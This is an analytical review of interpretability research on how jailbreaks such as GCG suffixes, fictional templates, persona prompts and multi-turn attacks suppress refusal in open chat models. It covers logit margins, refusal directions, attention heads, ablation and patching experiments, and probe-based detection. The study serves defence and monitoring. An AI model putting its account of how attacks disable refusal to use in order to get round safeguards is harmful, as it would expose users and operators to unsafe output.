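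The opening therefore changed in at least 90% of successful jailbreaks. But the check leaves out failed jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how often the first word changes when the model still refuses. For example, a persona prompt might change the opening from "I cannot" to "Sorry".

The matches were also concentrated in a few types of jailbreak, where they were very common. In one example, the model began with a standard refusal and then gave a second answer in a different persona. In another, the prompt asked for several numbered pieces of writing, so the compliant reply opened with the Roman numeral "I", which looks the same as the first word of "I cannot". A low overall error rate therefore doesn't mean that the error rate is low for one of these attacks.

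Kumar and Ahuja's main method measures the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities for the plain request and for the jailbreak, so it doesn't need word lists. It captures unexpected openings such as "However", but it also counts changes unrelated to refusal, such as a reply that opens with a heading.

### Following the margin through a reply

Measuring the margin at every token can reveal some of what the first one misses. Park and colleagues use several summaries. $S_0$ is the margin before the reply begins, $\bar S_{1:5}$ is the average over the first five reply tokens, and $\bar S$ is the average over the whole reply. The crossing time is the first reply token at which refusing words lead:

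$$t_{\text{cross}} = \min\{t \ge 1 : S_t < 0\}$$

Suppose $S_0$ is 1.1 and the next five margins are 1.0, 0.4, −0.6, −1.2 and −0.9. The crossing time is 3 and the five-token average is −0.26. A reply that ended there would also show a sign reversal, meaning that the margin starts positive but averages below zero over the reply. Sign reversals occurred in 40.0% of failed jailbreaks and 7.7% of successful ones.

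The margin "before generation" ($S_0$) and the first-token margin ($S_1$) should be practically the same, because the software picks the first reply token from the logits at the last prompt position. Their AUCs, averaged over the four models, were 0.698 and 0.699.

The study tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three attacks, with 60 harmful requests per attack for each model. The attacks were GCG suffixes, DeepInception (a fictional template), and a four-turn conversation whose last turn contained the harmful request. All replies used greedy decoding.

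### Calibrating the margin

Raw margins vary too much between models to compare directly. On benign requests in the multi-turn wrapper, the average $S_0$ was 5.25 for Mistral and 12.89 for Qwen. Park and colleagues therefore place the successful jailbreaks on a scale between two references for each combination:

$$\mathrm{RP} = \frac{M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}{M_{\text{benign}} - M_{\text{harmful}}}$$

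RP stands for relative position. *M* is the average of a summary, such as $\bar S$, over the successful jailbreaks, all the harmful attempts, or the benign requests in the same wrapper. An RP of 0 matches the average harmful attempt, and an RP of 1 matches the average benign request.

For the fictional template on Llama, $\bar S$ averaged −0.11 over all harmful attempts and +0.72 over the benign ones. The successful jailbreaks had an RP of 0.84, so their average was about −0.11 + 0.84 × 0.83 = 0.59.

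The table gives both positions for each combination, the AUC of the crossing time, and the effect of an early-stop rule discussed below.

| Model and attack | ASR | RP before the reply | RP over the reply | AUC of crossing time | ASR with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, suffix | 8.3% | 1.01 | 3.80 | 0.987 | 1.7% |
| Llama, multi-turn | 5.0% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.614 | 5.0% |
| Llama, fictional | 55.0% | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.799 | 8.3% |
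| Mistral, suffix | 56.7% | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.705 | 53.3% |
| Mistral, multi-turn | 5.0% | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.570 | 5.0% |
| Mistral, fictional | 80.0% | −0.18 | 0.00 | 0.667 | 0.0% |
| Qwen, suffix | 76.7% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.519 | 8.3% |
| Qwen, multi-turn | 40.0% | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.685 | 40.0% |
| Qwen, fictional | 58.3% | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.653 | 5.0% |
| Gemma, suffix | 33.3% | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.629 | 11.7% |
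| Gemma, multi-turn | 18.3% | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.528 | 18.3% |
| Gemma, fictional | 38.3% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.792 | 0.0% |

Park and colleagues argue that attacks with similar success rates can work in different ways. The fictional template succeeded on 55.0% of requests with Llama and 58.3% with Qwen, but the two model-template combinations were 0.57 apart when plotted by their two positions. The 95% interval for this distance is wide, from 0.24 to 1.03.

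### Why the position shrinks as attacks succeed

The harmful reference includes the successful jailbreaks, so they are partly compared with themselves. If *a* is the attack success rate, then

$$M_{\text{harmful}} = (1-a)\,M_{\text{failed}} + a\,M_{\text{success}}$$

Subtracting this from $M_{\text{success}}$ gives the numerator of the RP:

$$M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{harmful}} = (1-a)(M_{\text{success}} - M_{\text{failed}})$$

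Suppose the average margin is −1 for failed attempts, +1 for successful ones and +2 for benign requests. With a success rate of 10%, the harmful average is −0.8 and the RP is 1.8/2.8, or 0.64. With a success rate of 80%, the harmful average is 0.6 and the RP falls to 0.4/1.4, or 0.29, even though the margins of successful and failed attempts are the same in both cases.

When the success rate is high, a position near zero is therefore only weak evidence that successes resemble failures. For the suffix attack on Qwen, the crossing time also did not separate successes from failures, which supports the conclusion that they are similar.

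Park and colleagues describe 1 − *a* as a bound on the position, but it only scales the numerator. The suffix attack on Llama has a position of 3.80 even though 1 − *a* is 0.92. The benign and harmful averages were only 0.46 apart for that attack, and dividing by this small gap turned a modest difference in margin into a large position. The 3.80 also comes from just five successes.

The denominator causes other problems. For the fictional template on Mistral, the two references for $S_0$ were 0.06 apart, and using only failed attempts as the harmful reference changed the position from −0.18 to −3.10. For the suffix attacks on Mistral and Qwen, benign replies had a lower average margin than harmful ones, so moving towards the "benign" end was a shift towards refusing words.

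### How well does the margin predict success?

Pooling all 720 attempts makes the crossing time look like the best predictor. Averaging the AUCs of the 12 combinations gives a different ranking.

| Reading | AUC over all attempts | Average AUC within combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Average margin, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Average margin, whole reply | 0.758 | 0.750 |
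| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |
| Margin before the reply | 0.680 | 0.705 |

The crossing time falls from first place to last, probably because of the differences between combinations described earlier. The pre-reply margin improves, probably because the models' different scales no longer affect the comparison. The keyword baseline is close to the margins in both columns, so the margin's main advantage may be that a monitor can use it before the reply is complete.

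Even the within-combination averages somewhat overstate the separation. Park and colleagues orient each AUC so that a larger value means better separation, which turns an AUC of 0.4 into 0.6. With three successes and 57 failures, as in two of the combinations, a useless score would average an AUC of roughly 0.64 after this step.

The pooled AUC for the crossing time also depended on which judge labeled the outcomes. It was 0.784 with Llama Guard, 0.734 with the HarmBench classifier and 0.804 with GPT-4o.

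The results are weakest for Qwen. The crossing time was close to chance for the suffix attack, and the other two attacks on Qwen were the only model and attack combinations in which the margin and the projection on a refusal direction didn't move in opposite directions, as they were expected to. A word list that works on Llama may therefore need replacing for another model.

### Stopping a reply early

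The early-stop rule, which ends a reply if refusing words lead at least once in the first five tokens, lowered the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%. It stopped about 67% of the successful jailbreaks but also 46.0% of benign replies in the same wrappers, so it is only moderately selective.

The rule had no effect on multi-turn attacks. If it worked as described, refusing words must have had higher logits than complying words at some point within the first five tokens of all 41 successful multi-turn jailbreaks, so an early crossing does not always lead to a refusal.

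The reported false-alarm rate of 0.0% on plain benign requests is puzzling, because a direct answer to a harmless question should favour complying words from the start, and the rule stops such replies. The rule could have allowed these answers if common tokens on the refusing list, such as "I", briefly pushed the margin below zero. This must have happened in the 54.0% of wrapped benign replies that the rule let through.

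Alternatively, the test may have exempted replies in which refusing words never led. But that exemption would also let through any successful jailbreak that never crosses, which is the kind the rule most needs to stop. Park and colleagues say only that the 0.0% comes from a separate check, and they don't describe its prompts or how it treated such replies. The 46.0% figure is therefore the better guide to the rule's downside.

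The second version of the rule stops a reply only if $S_0$ is also below 6.3, which cut false alarms on wrapped benign requests to 12.6%. Its false-alarm rate was 0.0% on Qwen and 44.4% on Mistral, probably because the scale of $S_0$ differs between the models. Benign requests had an average $S_0$ above 12 in all three wrappers on Qwen and below 6 in all three on Mistral, so the cutoff largely disabled the rule on Qwen but not on Mistral. On Qwen, the reduction in attack success fell from 40.6 to 16.1 percentage points.

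### Decoding the middle layers

The final logits can't show at which layer refusing words took the lead. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, estimates this by treating a middle layer as if it were the last. It applies the model's final rescaling step and its unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the hidden state after layer *l*:

$$z^{(l)} = W_U \,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_n^{(l)}\big)$$

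The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, from which a researcher can calculate a margin at each layer. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, first adjusts the hidden state with a matrix $A_l$ and an offset $b_l$:

$$z^{(l)} = W_U \,\mathrm{norm}\big(A_l h_n^{(l)} + b_l\big)$$

Each layer has its own adjustment, trained to make the decoded probabilities match the model's final ones. This helps because middle layers may store information in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode.

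Suppose hidden states have three entries. The logit of "I" equals the first entry, the logit of "Sure" equals the second, and the third records that the request is harmful. If we ignore the rescaling, a harmful request has the state (1, 2, 5) at layer 10. Layer 20 then adds the third entry to the first, giving (6, 2, 5).

The logit lens gives a margin of +1 at layer 10 and −4 at layer 20, so refusal seems to appear at layer 20, although the information behind it is present much earlier. A tuned lens that has learned what layer 20 usually does would already give −4 at layer 10.

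Suppose a jailbreak stops layer 20 from making the addition. The logit lens gives +1 at both layers. The tuned lens gives −4 at layer 10 and +1 at layer 20, which looks like a refusal that formed and then disappeared, but the model never produced one. The tuned lens predicted the refusal from the harmful topic, as a probe might. Using both lenses and including harmless requests in the same wrapper helps reveal such errors.

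Li, Wu and Liu used a related method that measures how much each layer adds to the difference between the top refusing and complying logits. In five models, most layers pushed towards compliance, but a few late layers outweighed them. In Qwen3-4B, the last of the 36 layers alone added 53 points towards refusal. For one request to this model, the top refusing logit finished 23 points ahead. If that request was typical, a logit lens would have shown complying words well ahead until the final layer.

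The contributions added up to only 65% to 87% of the actual lead because the method leaves out some interactions between layers. The location of the refusal signal is also somewhat uncertain, since the main results put it in roughly the last 30% of layers, while an appendix lists contributing layers from 15 or 16 onward, about halfway up the network, in three models.

They also copied hidden states from plain harmful requests into altered versions in which refusing tokens no longer led complying ones. In Qwen3-4B, copying a single layer restored the lead most at layer 19, although the layers that pushed the token scores towards refusal started at layer 28. The most effective layer to copy also came before the main refusing layers in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The exact layers are uncertain because each model was tested on only 20 prompts, but the results suggest that information needed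 for refusal is present before refusing tokens take the lead. A logit lens may therefore show when the model turns a refusal into words but not when the refusal began to form.

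## Tracing and testing the path from attention to output

The four readings fit together into one possible account of how a jailbreak works:

1. Near the end of the prompt, some attention heads attend less to the harmful request and more to the wrapper.
2. These heads then write less along the refusal direction.
3. The hidden state at the last position moves away from the states of refused prompts.
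4. Complying tokens get higher logits than refusing tokens, and the model starts to answer.

Each step could occur without causing the next. A suffix might draw attention away from the request and also raise the logit of "Sure" by a separate route. Restoring the attention would then leave the reply unchanged. Researchers can check whether the measurements change together, but to test whether one step causes the next, they also have to alter something inside the model and observe the effect.

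### Splitting a reading among components

Because a hidden state is a running sum, a researcher can split its dot product with any fixed vector *d* into one term for each component, such as a head or an MLP block:

$$d \cdot h = d \cdot c_1 + d \cdot c_2 + \dots + d \cdot c_m$$

Here $c_1$ to $c_m$ are the components' outputs. This method is called direct attribution. If *d* is the refusal direction, the terms sum to the projection. If *d* is the unembedding vector of a complying token minus that of a refusing token, they sum to the logit margin between the two tokens, ignoring the final rescaling step.

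In the earlier example, the refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8), the average harmful prompt was at (4, 3) and a jailbroken prompt was at (3, 0). Suppose the logit of "Sure" equals the first entry, and the logit of "I" equals half the first entry plus the second. The vector for the margin is then (0.5, −1). In the table, each arrow goes from the plain request to the jailbroken one.

| Component | Output | Projection on the refusal direction | Logit margin |
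|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 2) → (1, 0) | 3.4 → 0.6 | −0.5 → 0.5 |
| Head B | (1, 0) → (2, −1) | 0.6 → 0.4 | 0.5 → 2.0 |
| Everything else | (0, 1) → (0, 1) | 0.8 → 0.8 | −1.0 → −1.0 |
| Total | (4, 3) → (3, 0) | 4.8 → 1.8 | −1.0 → 1.5 |

Head A accounts for 2.8 of the 3.0 points that the projection loses. But head B accounts for 1.5 of the 2.5 points that the margin gains, so the largest contributor differs between the two targets.

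Direct attribution also counts only what a component itself writes. If an early head copies information about the request to a position where head A reads it, the method attributes the whole effect to head A. Components near the output therefore tend to look more important than they are, especially when the target is a logit difference.

### The heads that write refusal

Arditi and colleagues used direct attribution to find the eight heads in Qwen 1.8B Chat described earlier. When the adversarial suffix was present, these heads wrote less along the refusal direction and attended less to the instruction. This is direct evidence that the first two steps happen together in the same heads.

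The random suffixes are an important control because heads chosen for their high scores on one set of prompts will probably score lower after almost any change to those prompts. The adversarial suffix lowered the heads' contributions much more than the random suffixes did, so the way the heads were chosen can't explain the result.

The reason the heads wrote less is less clear. They may have attended too little to the request, or the suffix tokens they attended to instead may have counteracted refusal. In Yin, Han and Li's token-level results, described earlier, the wrapper tokens supplied most of the change and the request tokens very little, which favours the second explanation, at least for the models they tested.

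*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) used a logit difference as the target and covers five Llama and Vicuna models and seven kinds of attack. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) appears to be an earlier version of the same work, with the same seven authors and the same numbers of models and attacks, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

The team chose the tokens by training probes to separate harmful prompts from safe ones, then checking which tokens lay furthest toward each end of the probe's direction. For Llama-2-7B, these were "Sure" and "Sorry". The team then scored every head and MLP block by how much it favoured the refusing token over the complying one, sorted the scores, and placed the cutoff at the largest gap between adjacent scores.

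In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 stood out for promoting refusal on harmful prompts, and one in layer 26 for promoting compliance on safe ones. Among the MLP blocks, the one in layer 22 contributed most to compliance, while no single block contributed much to refusal. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version of Llama-2-7B, so fine-tuning seems to have left them in place.

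The refusal head's output decoded to words such as "sorry" on harmful prompts and to "Hi", "Hello" and "welcome" on safe ones. The head may therefore produce several kinds of polite opening, including apologies.

The next table shows how the two heads in Llama-2-7B responded to each attack. A value of 1 equals the affirmation head's average on safe prompts or the refusal head's average on plain harmful prompts.

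| Prompt | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG suffix | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (reworded request) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM (request nested in a writing task) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (request encoded in a programming task) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| DeepInception (fictional template) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| AutoDAN (persona text) | 0.02 | 0.76 |
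| GPTFuzz (altered role-play template) | 0.07 | 0.28 |

The results He and colleagues report don't support their conclusion that all the attacks suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmation components. GCG and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzz barely activated the affirmation head. Across all five models, the refusal head stayed within 5% of its level on plain harmful requests in 8 of the 35 combinations of model and attack.

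The attacks succeeded on 23% to 41% of requests to Llama-2-7B. If the averages include failed attempts, a value near 1.00 may partly come from prompts the model refused.

The PAIR result is easier to trust because it matches other evidence. Chua and colleagues found that PAIR left the projection on the refusal direction intact in Llama-3.1-8B even though the model complied. In He and colleagues' study, PAIR left the refusal head at 0.99 in both 13-billion-parameter models and at 0.91 in Llama-3-8B. The second step of the chain may not occur when an attack rewords the request.

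The GCG result is harder to reconcile with the rest. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that successful suffixes lowered the refusal reading in Llama-2-7B. Other heads may account for that fall while this one still pushes the output toward "sorry". He and colleagues scored the heads only by direct attribution and never switched one off, so it is unknown whether Llama-2-7B needs this head to refuse.

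### How well the readings agree

He and colleagues also correlated a probe's estimated probability that a jailbreak prompt was safe with the affirmation head's activation minus the refusal head's. The correlations ranged from 0.64 in Vicuna-7B to 0.79 in Llama-2-7B. The reported p-values suggest that each correlation comes from only about 15 to 30 prompts.

Some of this correlation is built in, because the heads' outputs are part of the later hidden states that the probe reads, and the tokens used to score the heads came from the probe's direction. The two measurements would probably agree even if neither was closely related to the final reply.

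Replies that began with a refusal and then gave an answer were an exception. For the same shift in the heads, the probe rated the prompts that led to these replies as less safe than prompts the model answered directly. In one AutoDAN example on Llama-2-7B, the refusal head was active during the first few reply tokens, then weakened as the model began to answer. A chain that ends at the first reply token leaves out this kind of jailbreak.

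Park and colleagues tested the last step of the chain by comparing the logit margin with the projection on a refusal direction. They calculated one direction for each model, at about half the network's depth, and measured both quantities from the last prompt position through the first few reply tokens. They expected the margin and the projection to be negatively correlated.

The correlation was negative in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and attack. On Llama, its magnitude was at least 0.70 for all three attacks. The largest magnitude was 0.46 on Mistral and 0.50 on Gemma. On Qwen, the correlation was positive for the multi-turn and fictional attacks and averaged about zero across all three. Measuring at a quarter or three-quarters of the network's depth gave similar results.

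If each sign were a coin flip, at least 10 of 12 would come out as expected about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the 12 results come from only four models. Park and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to word lists that fit Qwen badly, but it could also be the direction that fits badly, and correlation alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

The timing on Llama also fits the chain poorly. The margin usually moved one token before the projection, although the middle layers come before the logits within a single forward pass. Park and colleagues attribute this to feedback from the token just written. Once the model has written "Sure", that word may make the next hidden state look less like refusal. Readings at the last prompt position avoid this problem because the reply hasn't started.

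### Four ways to intervene

Correlations can't establish that one step causes the next, so researchers change the computation while the model is running. They mainly use four methods.

| Method | What it changes | What a changed reply establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes a direction or a component's output | The model relied on it for these prompts | Backup components can hide its role |
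| Addition | Adds a vector to the hidden states | The vector is enough to produce the behaviour | A large vector can disrupt the model |
| Attention knockout | Stops some tokens from attending to others | The reply depends on information taking that route | The blocked attention goes to other tokens |
| Activation patching | Copies an activation from another run | The copied activation carries information that affects the reply | The mixture of two runs may never occur naturally |

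Ablating a direction subtracts a hidden state's component along it:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

For the harmful prompt at (4, 3), the projection is 4.8, so the formula subtracts 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.12, −0.84), which has a projection of zero. Addition does the reverse. Adding the difference in means from that example, (3, 4), to the average harmless state, (1, −1), gives the average harmful state, (4, 3).

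Attention knockout sets the raw attention scores between two groups of tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero after the softmax. The other weights then grow so that they still sum to one. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the template, 0.2 to the request and 0.2 to the suffix, knocking out the suffix changes these to 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The knockout therefore removes the suffix's influence and increases attention to the request by a quarter.

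Patching an activation from a refused run into a jailbroken one tests whether the activation can restore refusal, and patching in the reverse direction tests whether the activation can make the model comply.

### Removing and adding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues tested their refusal direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction throughout the network reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions, which they normally answered.

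Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal. Their results are good evidence that it affects the reply, but don't establish what it represents. When they added it to Gemma 7B and asked about the benefits of yoga, the model declined and warned that yoga could be dangerous. At least in that reply, the direction seems to have represented harm as well as a tendency to refuse. They acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger".

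Neither test used a jailbreak. Ablation shows that removing this one component can make a model stop refusing. A jailbreak might work by reducing the same component, or it might leave the component unchanged and affect something later in the network, as PAIR may do. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher has to intervene on prompts that contain a jailbreak.

### Blocking and copying what the template tokens read

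Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B. When they blocked the template tokens after the message from attending to the suffix, 1,000 previously successful jailbreaks consistently failed. They blocked this attention at every layer, so the result doesn't show which layers matter.

With the knockout in place, the jailbreaks still nearly always failed when Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to begin with various tokens, including blank space, random punctuation and "Sure". They ran this test because GCG optimises a suffix to make the model open with words such as "Sure", and the knockout might have stopped the jailbreaks only by preventing that opening.

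They then supplied a longer opening that agreed to the request, which is often enough to jailbreak a model without any suffix. For most suffixes, the knockout still stopped over 60% of the jailbreaks. The information that passes from the suffix to the template tokens must therefore affect more than the opening words of the response.

The knockout can't separate the effect of losing the suffix from the effect of regaining attention to the request, for the reason given above. Their defence, described earlier, helps separate the two because it shrinks vectors after the softmax, so the removed weight doesn't go to other tokens. It still cut GCG success by more than half on all three models. For many of these attacks, weakening what the template tokens receive seems to be enough to stop the jailbreak, without directing more attention to the request.

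The patching experiment ran in the opposite direction. It used 300 pairs of prompts, each pairing the same harmful instruction with a suffix that worked and one that failed, which was either random or another GCG suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran the failed prompt but replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens, in every layer, with those from the successful prompt. In most pairs, the model then complied. Extending the patch into the reply increased compliance slightly, with most of the gain coming from the first few tokens.

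The information that the template tokens gather through attention is therefore mostly enough to make the jailbreak work. But the patch can't isolate the suffix's effect, because the copied outputs also include information those tokens took from the instruction.

These experiments connect the first step of the chain to the reply without testing the two steps in between. Ben-Tov and colleagues didn't measure whether the knockout restored the projection on a refusal direction, and they leave that and the role of the MLP blocks to later work. They also calculated a direction from the difference between successful and failed GCG prompts. The suffix's contribution along this direction, like its overall dominance, was related to how many instructions the suffix worked on. This direction may overlap with the refusal direction, but they did not compare the two.

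### The fewest changes that restore refusal

Kumar and Ahuja start from a successful jailbreak and search for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse again. Their method, LOCA, explains one prompt at a time, because the same attack may work for different reasons on different requests. It runs the model twice, once on the plain request, which the model refuses, and once on the jailbreak, which it answers.

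1. Match the tokens in the two prompts. The template tokens match one to one. For the rest, LOCA repeats or skips the plain request's tokens until the lengths agree, so if the jailbreak text is ten times as long, each request token serves as the match for about ten jailbreak tokens.
2. Choose a layer and take a list of candidate directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on it.
3. For every token and direction, estimate how much copying the plain run's value would bring the jailbreak's next-token probabilities closer to those of the refusal.
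4. Make the change with the largest estimated effect, recalculate all the estimates, and repeat.

The estimate in step 3 multiplies a slope by a distance. Suppose the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities falls by 0.4 for each unit of movement along a direction at some token, and the plain run's value is 3 units further along. The estimated improvement is then 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This takes much less compute than running the model once for every possible change, but it assumes the slope stays the same over the whole distance.

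On Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA restored refusal with an average of six to eight changes in the early layers, and by layer 7 it succeeded on every prompt tested. On Gemma-3-27B, it became reliable from about layer 36, with an average of nine changes. In Kumar and Ahuja's comparison, two methods from 2025, one by Lee and colleagues and the other by Yeo and colleagues, generally failed even after 20 changes. The jailbreaks came from a collection covering 35 attack methods. The sample size is unclear because the main text gives 225 prompts for Llama and 140 for Gemma-3, but the caption to the results gives 50.

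The two earlier methods had a different purpose, so Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt them. Both average the slope over all tokens and choose all their changes at once. To see how much these differences matter, Kumar and Ahuja removed LOCA's token-specific slopes and its repeated recalculation, and tested the reduced versions on Gemma-2-2B. Both did worse than the full method, so the effect of one change evidently depends on which others are already in place.

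In these results, LOCA counts as successful when the first reply token matches the first token of the original refusal (often "I" for Llama). This match doesn't guarantee that the model refuses, so a complete refusal may require more changes than reported.

The location of the changes gives some information about how refusal forms. At layer 3 of Llama, LOCA's changes were mostly at tokens in the user's message. By layer 15, they were mostly at template tokens, along with some punctuation in the message. This fits the patching results from Hu, Wang and colleagues described earlier, in which the most effective layers were deeper at later tokens.

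In one example, an AutoDAN prompt jailbroke Llama with the claim that it was running in a special developer mode. Two changes at layer 11 restored refusal. The first, at the word "assistant" in the template, strengthened a direction usually active on harmful requests. The second, at a punctuation mark, weakened a direction usually active on harmless coding requests. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak suppressed a sign of harm and made the prompt resemble an ordinary coding task.

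At layer 3, the same prompt required five changes. The last one strengthened a direction associated with mostly harmless questions, which should have made refusal less likely. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that direction, so the labels in the layer 11 explanation may also be wrong.

LOCA's changes make the model refuse again, but this doesn't establish that the jailbreak worked by making the opposite changes. Llama's autoencoder has more than 125,000 directions at each layer, and the search can choose any of them at any token. With so many options, it might find a few changes that force the word "I" without undoing what the jailbreak did. A useful control would repeat the search but replace the plain run with a run on an unrelated prompt whose reply also begins with "I". If six changes were again enough, the small number would be much weaker evidence about how the jailbreak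 worked.

### Redundancy can hide a cause

Suppose two heads each add 3 to the projection on the refusal direction, and a model refuses whenever the total is above 2. Switching off either head leaves a total of 3, so the model still refuses and each head looks irrelevant. Switching off both leaves 0, and the model stops refusing. Testing heads one at a time would miss both of them and fail to explain a jailbreak that works by suppressing them together.

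An informal experiment posted to an online forum in 2026 suggests that refusal may be redundant across layers in Llama-3.1-8B. The author calculated a separate refusal direction for each layer. Ablating each layer's own direction gave an attack success rate of 97% on 100 harmful prompts, the same as ablating the single best direction at every layer. Leaving out layer 12, the source of that best direction, gave 98%, and the author concludes that no single layer is necessary.

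This conclusion may go too far. The residual stream carries layer 12's output to layer 13, where the experiment removes layer 13's refusal direction. If the two layers' refusal directions are similar, this step also removes most of layer 12's contribution. The result would then look the same even if layer 12 contributed most to the refusal. The experiment also covered only one model and used keyword matching to detect refusals, which mislabelled several compliant replies.

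Redundancy also complicates positive results, because several different directions can each cause refusal. A successful addition test therefore can't show which of them a jailbreak suppresses.

### States the model never reaches by itself

An intervention is informative only if the altered model still works in roughly the usual way. In the forum experiment, adding the refusal direction at its natural length produced coherent refusals. Adding a much larger multiple of it made the model repeat "prohibited" until the reply ended. A judge might reasonably count both results as non-compliance, but only the first resembles ordinary refusal.

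Arditi and colleagues measured how well the altered models predicted ordinary text, and the results suggest that ablation disturbs a model less than adding or subtracting a fixed vector does. Kumar and Ahuja prefer patching for a related reason. Patching copies a value from a real run, so researchers don't have to guess how large the change should be.

Patching can still create unnatural combinations. Suppose two features always occur together, so the model only produces (0, 0) or (1, 1). Copying just the first entry of (1, 1) into (0, 0) gives (1, 0), which no prompt produces. LOCA makes this kind of partial copy, often between tokens with unrelated meanings.

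Comparing an intervention with random ones of the same size is a good check. In Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's study, random vectors stopped many jailbreaks, so an intervention that stops only slightly more may work mainly by disturbing the model.

### The missing links

Most of the evidence about attention comes from suffixes, which a researcher can block without changing the request. PAIR rewrites the request itself, so there is no separate text to block.

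The chain from attention to output may also describe persona and role-play attacks, but the evidence for them is much weaker. The best evidence is Kadali and Papalexakis's experiment with skipped attention blocks, which had no random control.

No experiment described here tests all four steps together, even for suffixes. A researcher could take successful jailbreaks, block the template tokens from attending to the suffix, and record the projection, the logit margin and the full reply. They could then block the same attention again while holding the projection at its jailbroken value.

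If refusal returned in the first run but not in the second, the suffix would have worked at least partly by lowering the refusal direction, as in the proposed chain. If refusal returned in both, the suffix must also affect the reply by a route that doesn't involve that direction. Running the test with several directions, including one for harmfulness, would help identify that route.

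## Predicting the final behaviour from internal readings

A reading can predict the reply without causing it. For a monitor that is enough, because it only has to flag the right prompts. But research on jailbreak detection often treats three tasks as one:

1. Recognising a jailbreak, whether or not it works.
2. Predicting whether the model will comply.
3. Predicting how harmful the reply will be.

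The next table gives invented counts for a detector tested on 1,000 ordinary prompts and 100 jailbreaks, 20 of which succeed.

| Prompts | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Jailbreaks that fail | 80 | 76 | 95% |

The detector distinguishes jailbreaks from ordinary prompts very well, with an AUC of 0.97. It predicts which jailbreaks will succeed no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.5, because it flags successful and failed ones equally often. If a researcher counts ordinary prompts as failed jailbreaks, the AUC for predicting success rises to about 0.94, although the detector still can't distinguish successful jailbreaks from failed ones.

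The third task requires graded labels. Suppose two jailbreaks succeed, one with a vague outline that a judge scores at 0.55 and the other with exact instructions that score 1. Yes-or-no labels mark both as successes, so a probe trained on them is not trained to rank the second above the first.

### Success on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict whether each attack would succeed, using yes-or-no labels from the HarmBench classifier. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes were over 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on two others.

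The training and test data contained the same attack methods, whose success rates differed widely. On the Mistral model, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best one over 90%. A probe that only recognised the method could therefore predict success much better than chance.

Kirch and colleagues tested transfer by holding out each of the ten most successful attacks in turn. Mean accuracy on the held-out attack was typically below 70%, and many individual results were worse than random guessing. Accuracy was consistently higher for Mistral.

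They conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different internal features. That may be right, but a probe that had learned only which methods usually work would also fail on a new method. Their interventions are better evidence that the probes detect something relevant to the reply, because using the probes to alter hidden states made the models comply more or less often. Non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones.

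### One attack under six personas

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* keeps the attack fixed and changes only the system prompt. The model received either no persona or one of five based on the Big Five personality traits, such as openness and agreeableness. These prompts had nothing to do with safety, but one attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 2% of the time with no persona and 58% with a conscientious one.

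For the internal measurements, the researchers used the same kind of attack on Llama-2-13B, with 50 harmful requests under each of the six conditions. Of the 300 attempts, 56 succeeded, and the success rate ranged from 6% for the agreeable persona to 38% for the open one.

A linear probe was trained on the hidden state at the last prompt token to separate successful jailbreaks from failed ones. In five-fold cross-validation, its AUC was between 0.971 and 0.976, depending on the layer.

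The number of successes isn't the main weakness. If the 300 attempts were independent, the margin of error on an AUC of 0.97 would be only about 0.03. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that adding many negative examples generally helps a probe that has ten or fewer positive ones, although its tasks involved misaligned behaviour, not jailbreaks.

A bigger problem is that the attempts come from only 50 requests, each with six versions. The researchers balanced the folds by outcome, which doesn't guarantee that all six versions of a request are in the same fold. The probe could therefore do well by recognising requests that succeed under most personas.

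The personas alone can't explain the result, because ranking attempts only by their persona's overall success rate would give an AUC of about 0.67. A more demanding baseline would predict each attempt from the same request's results under the other five personas.

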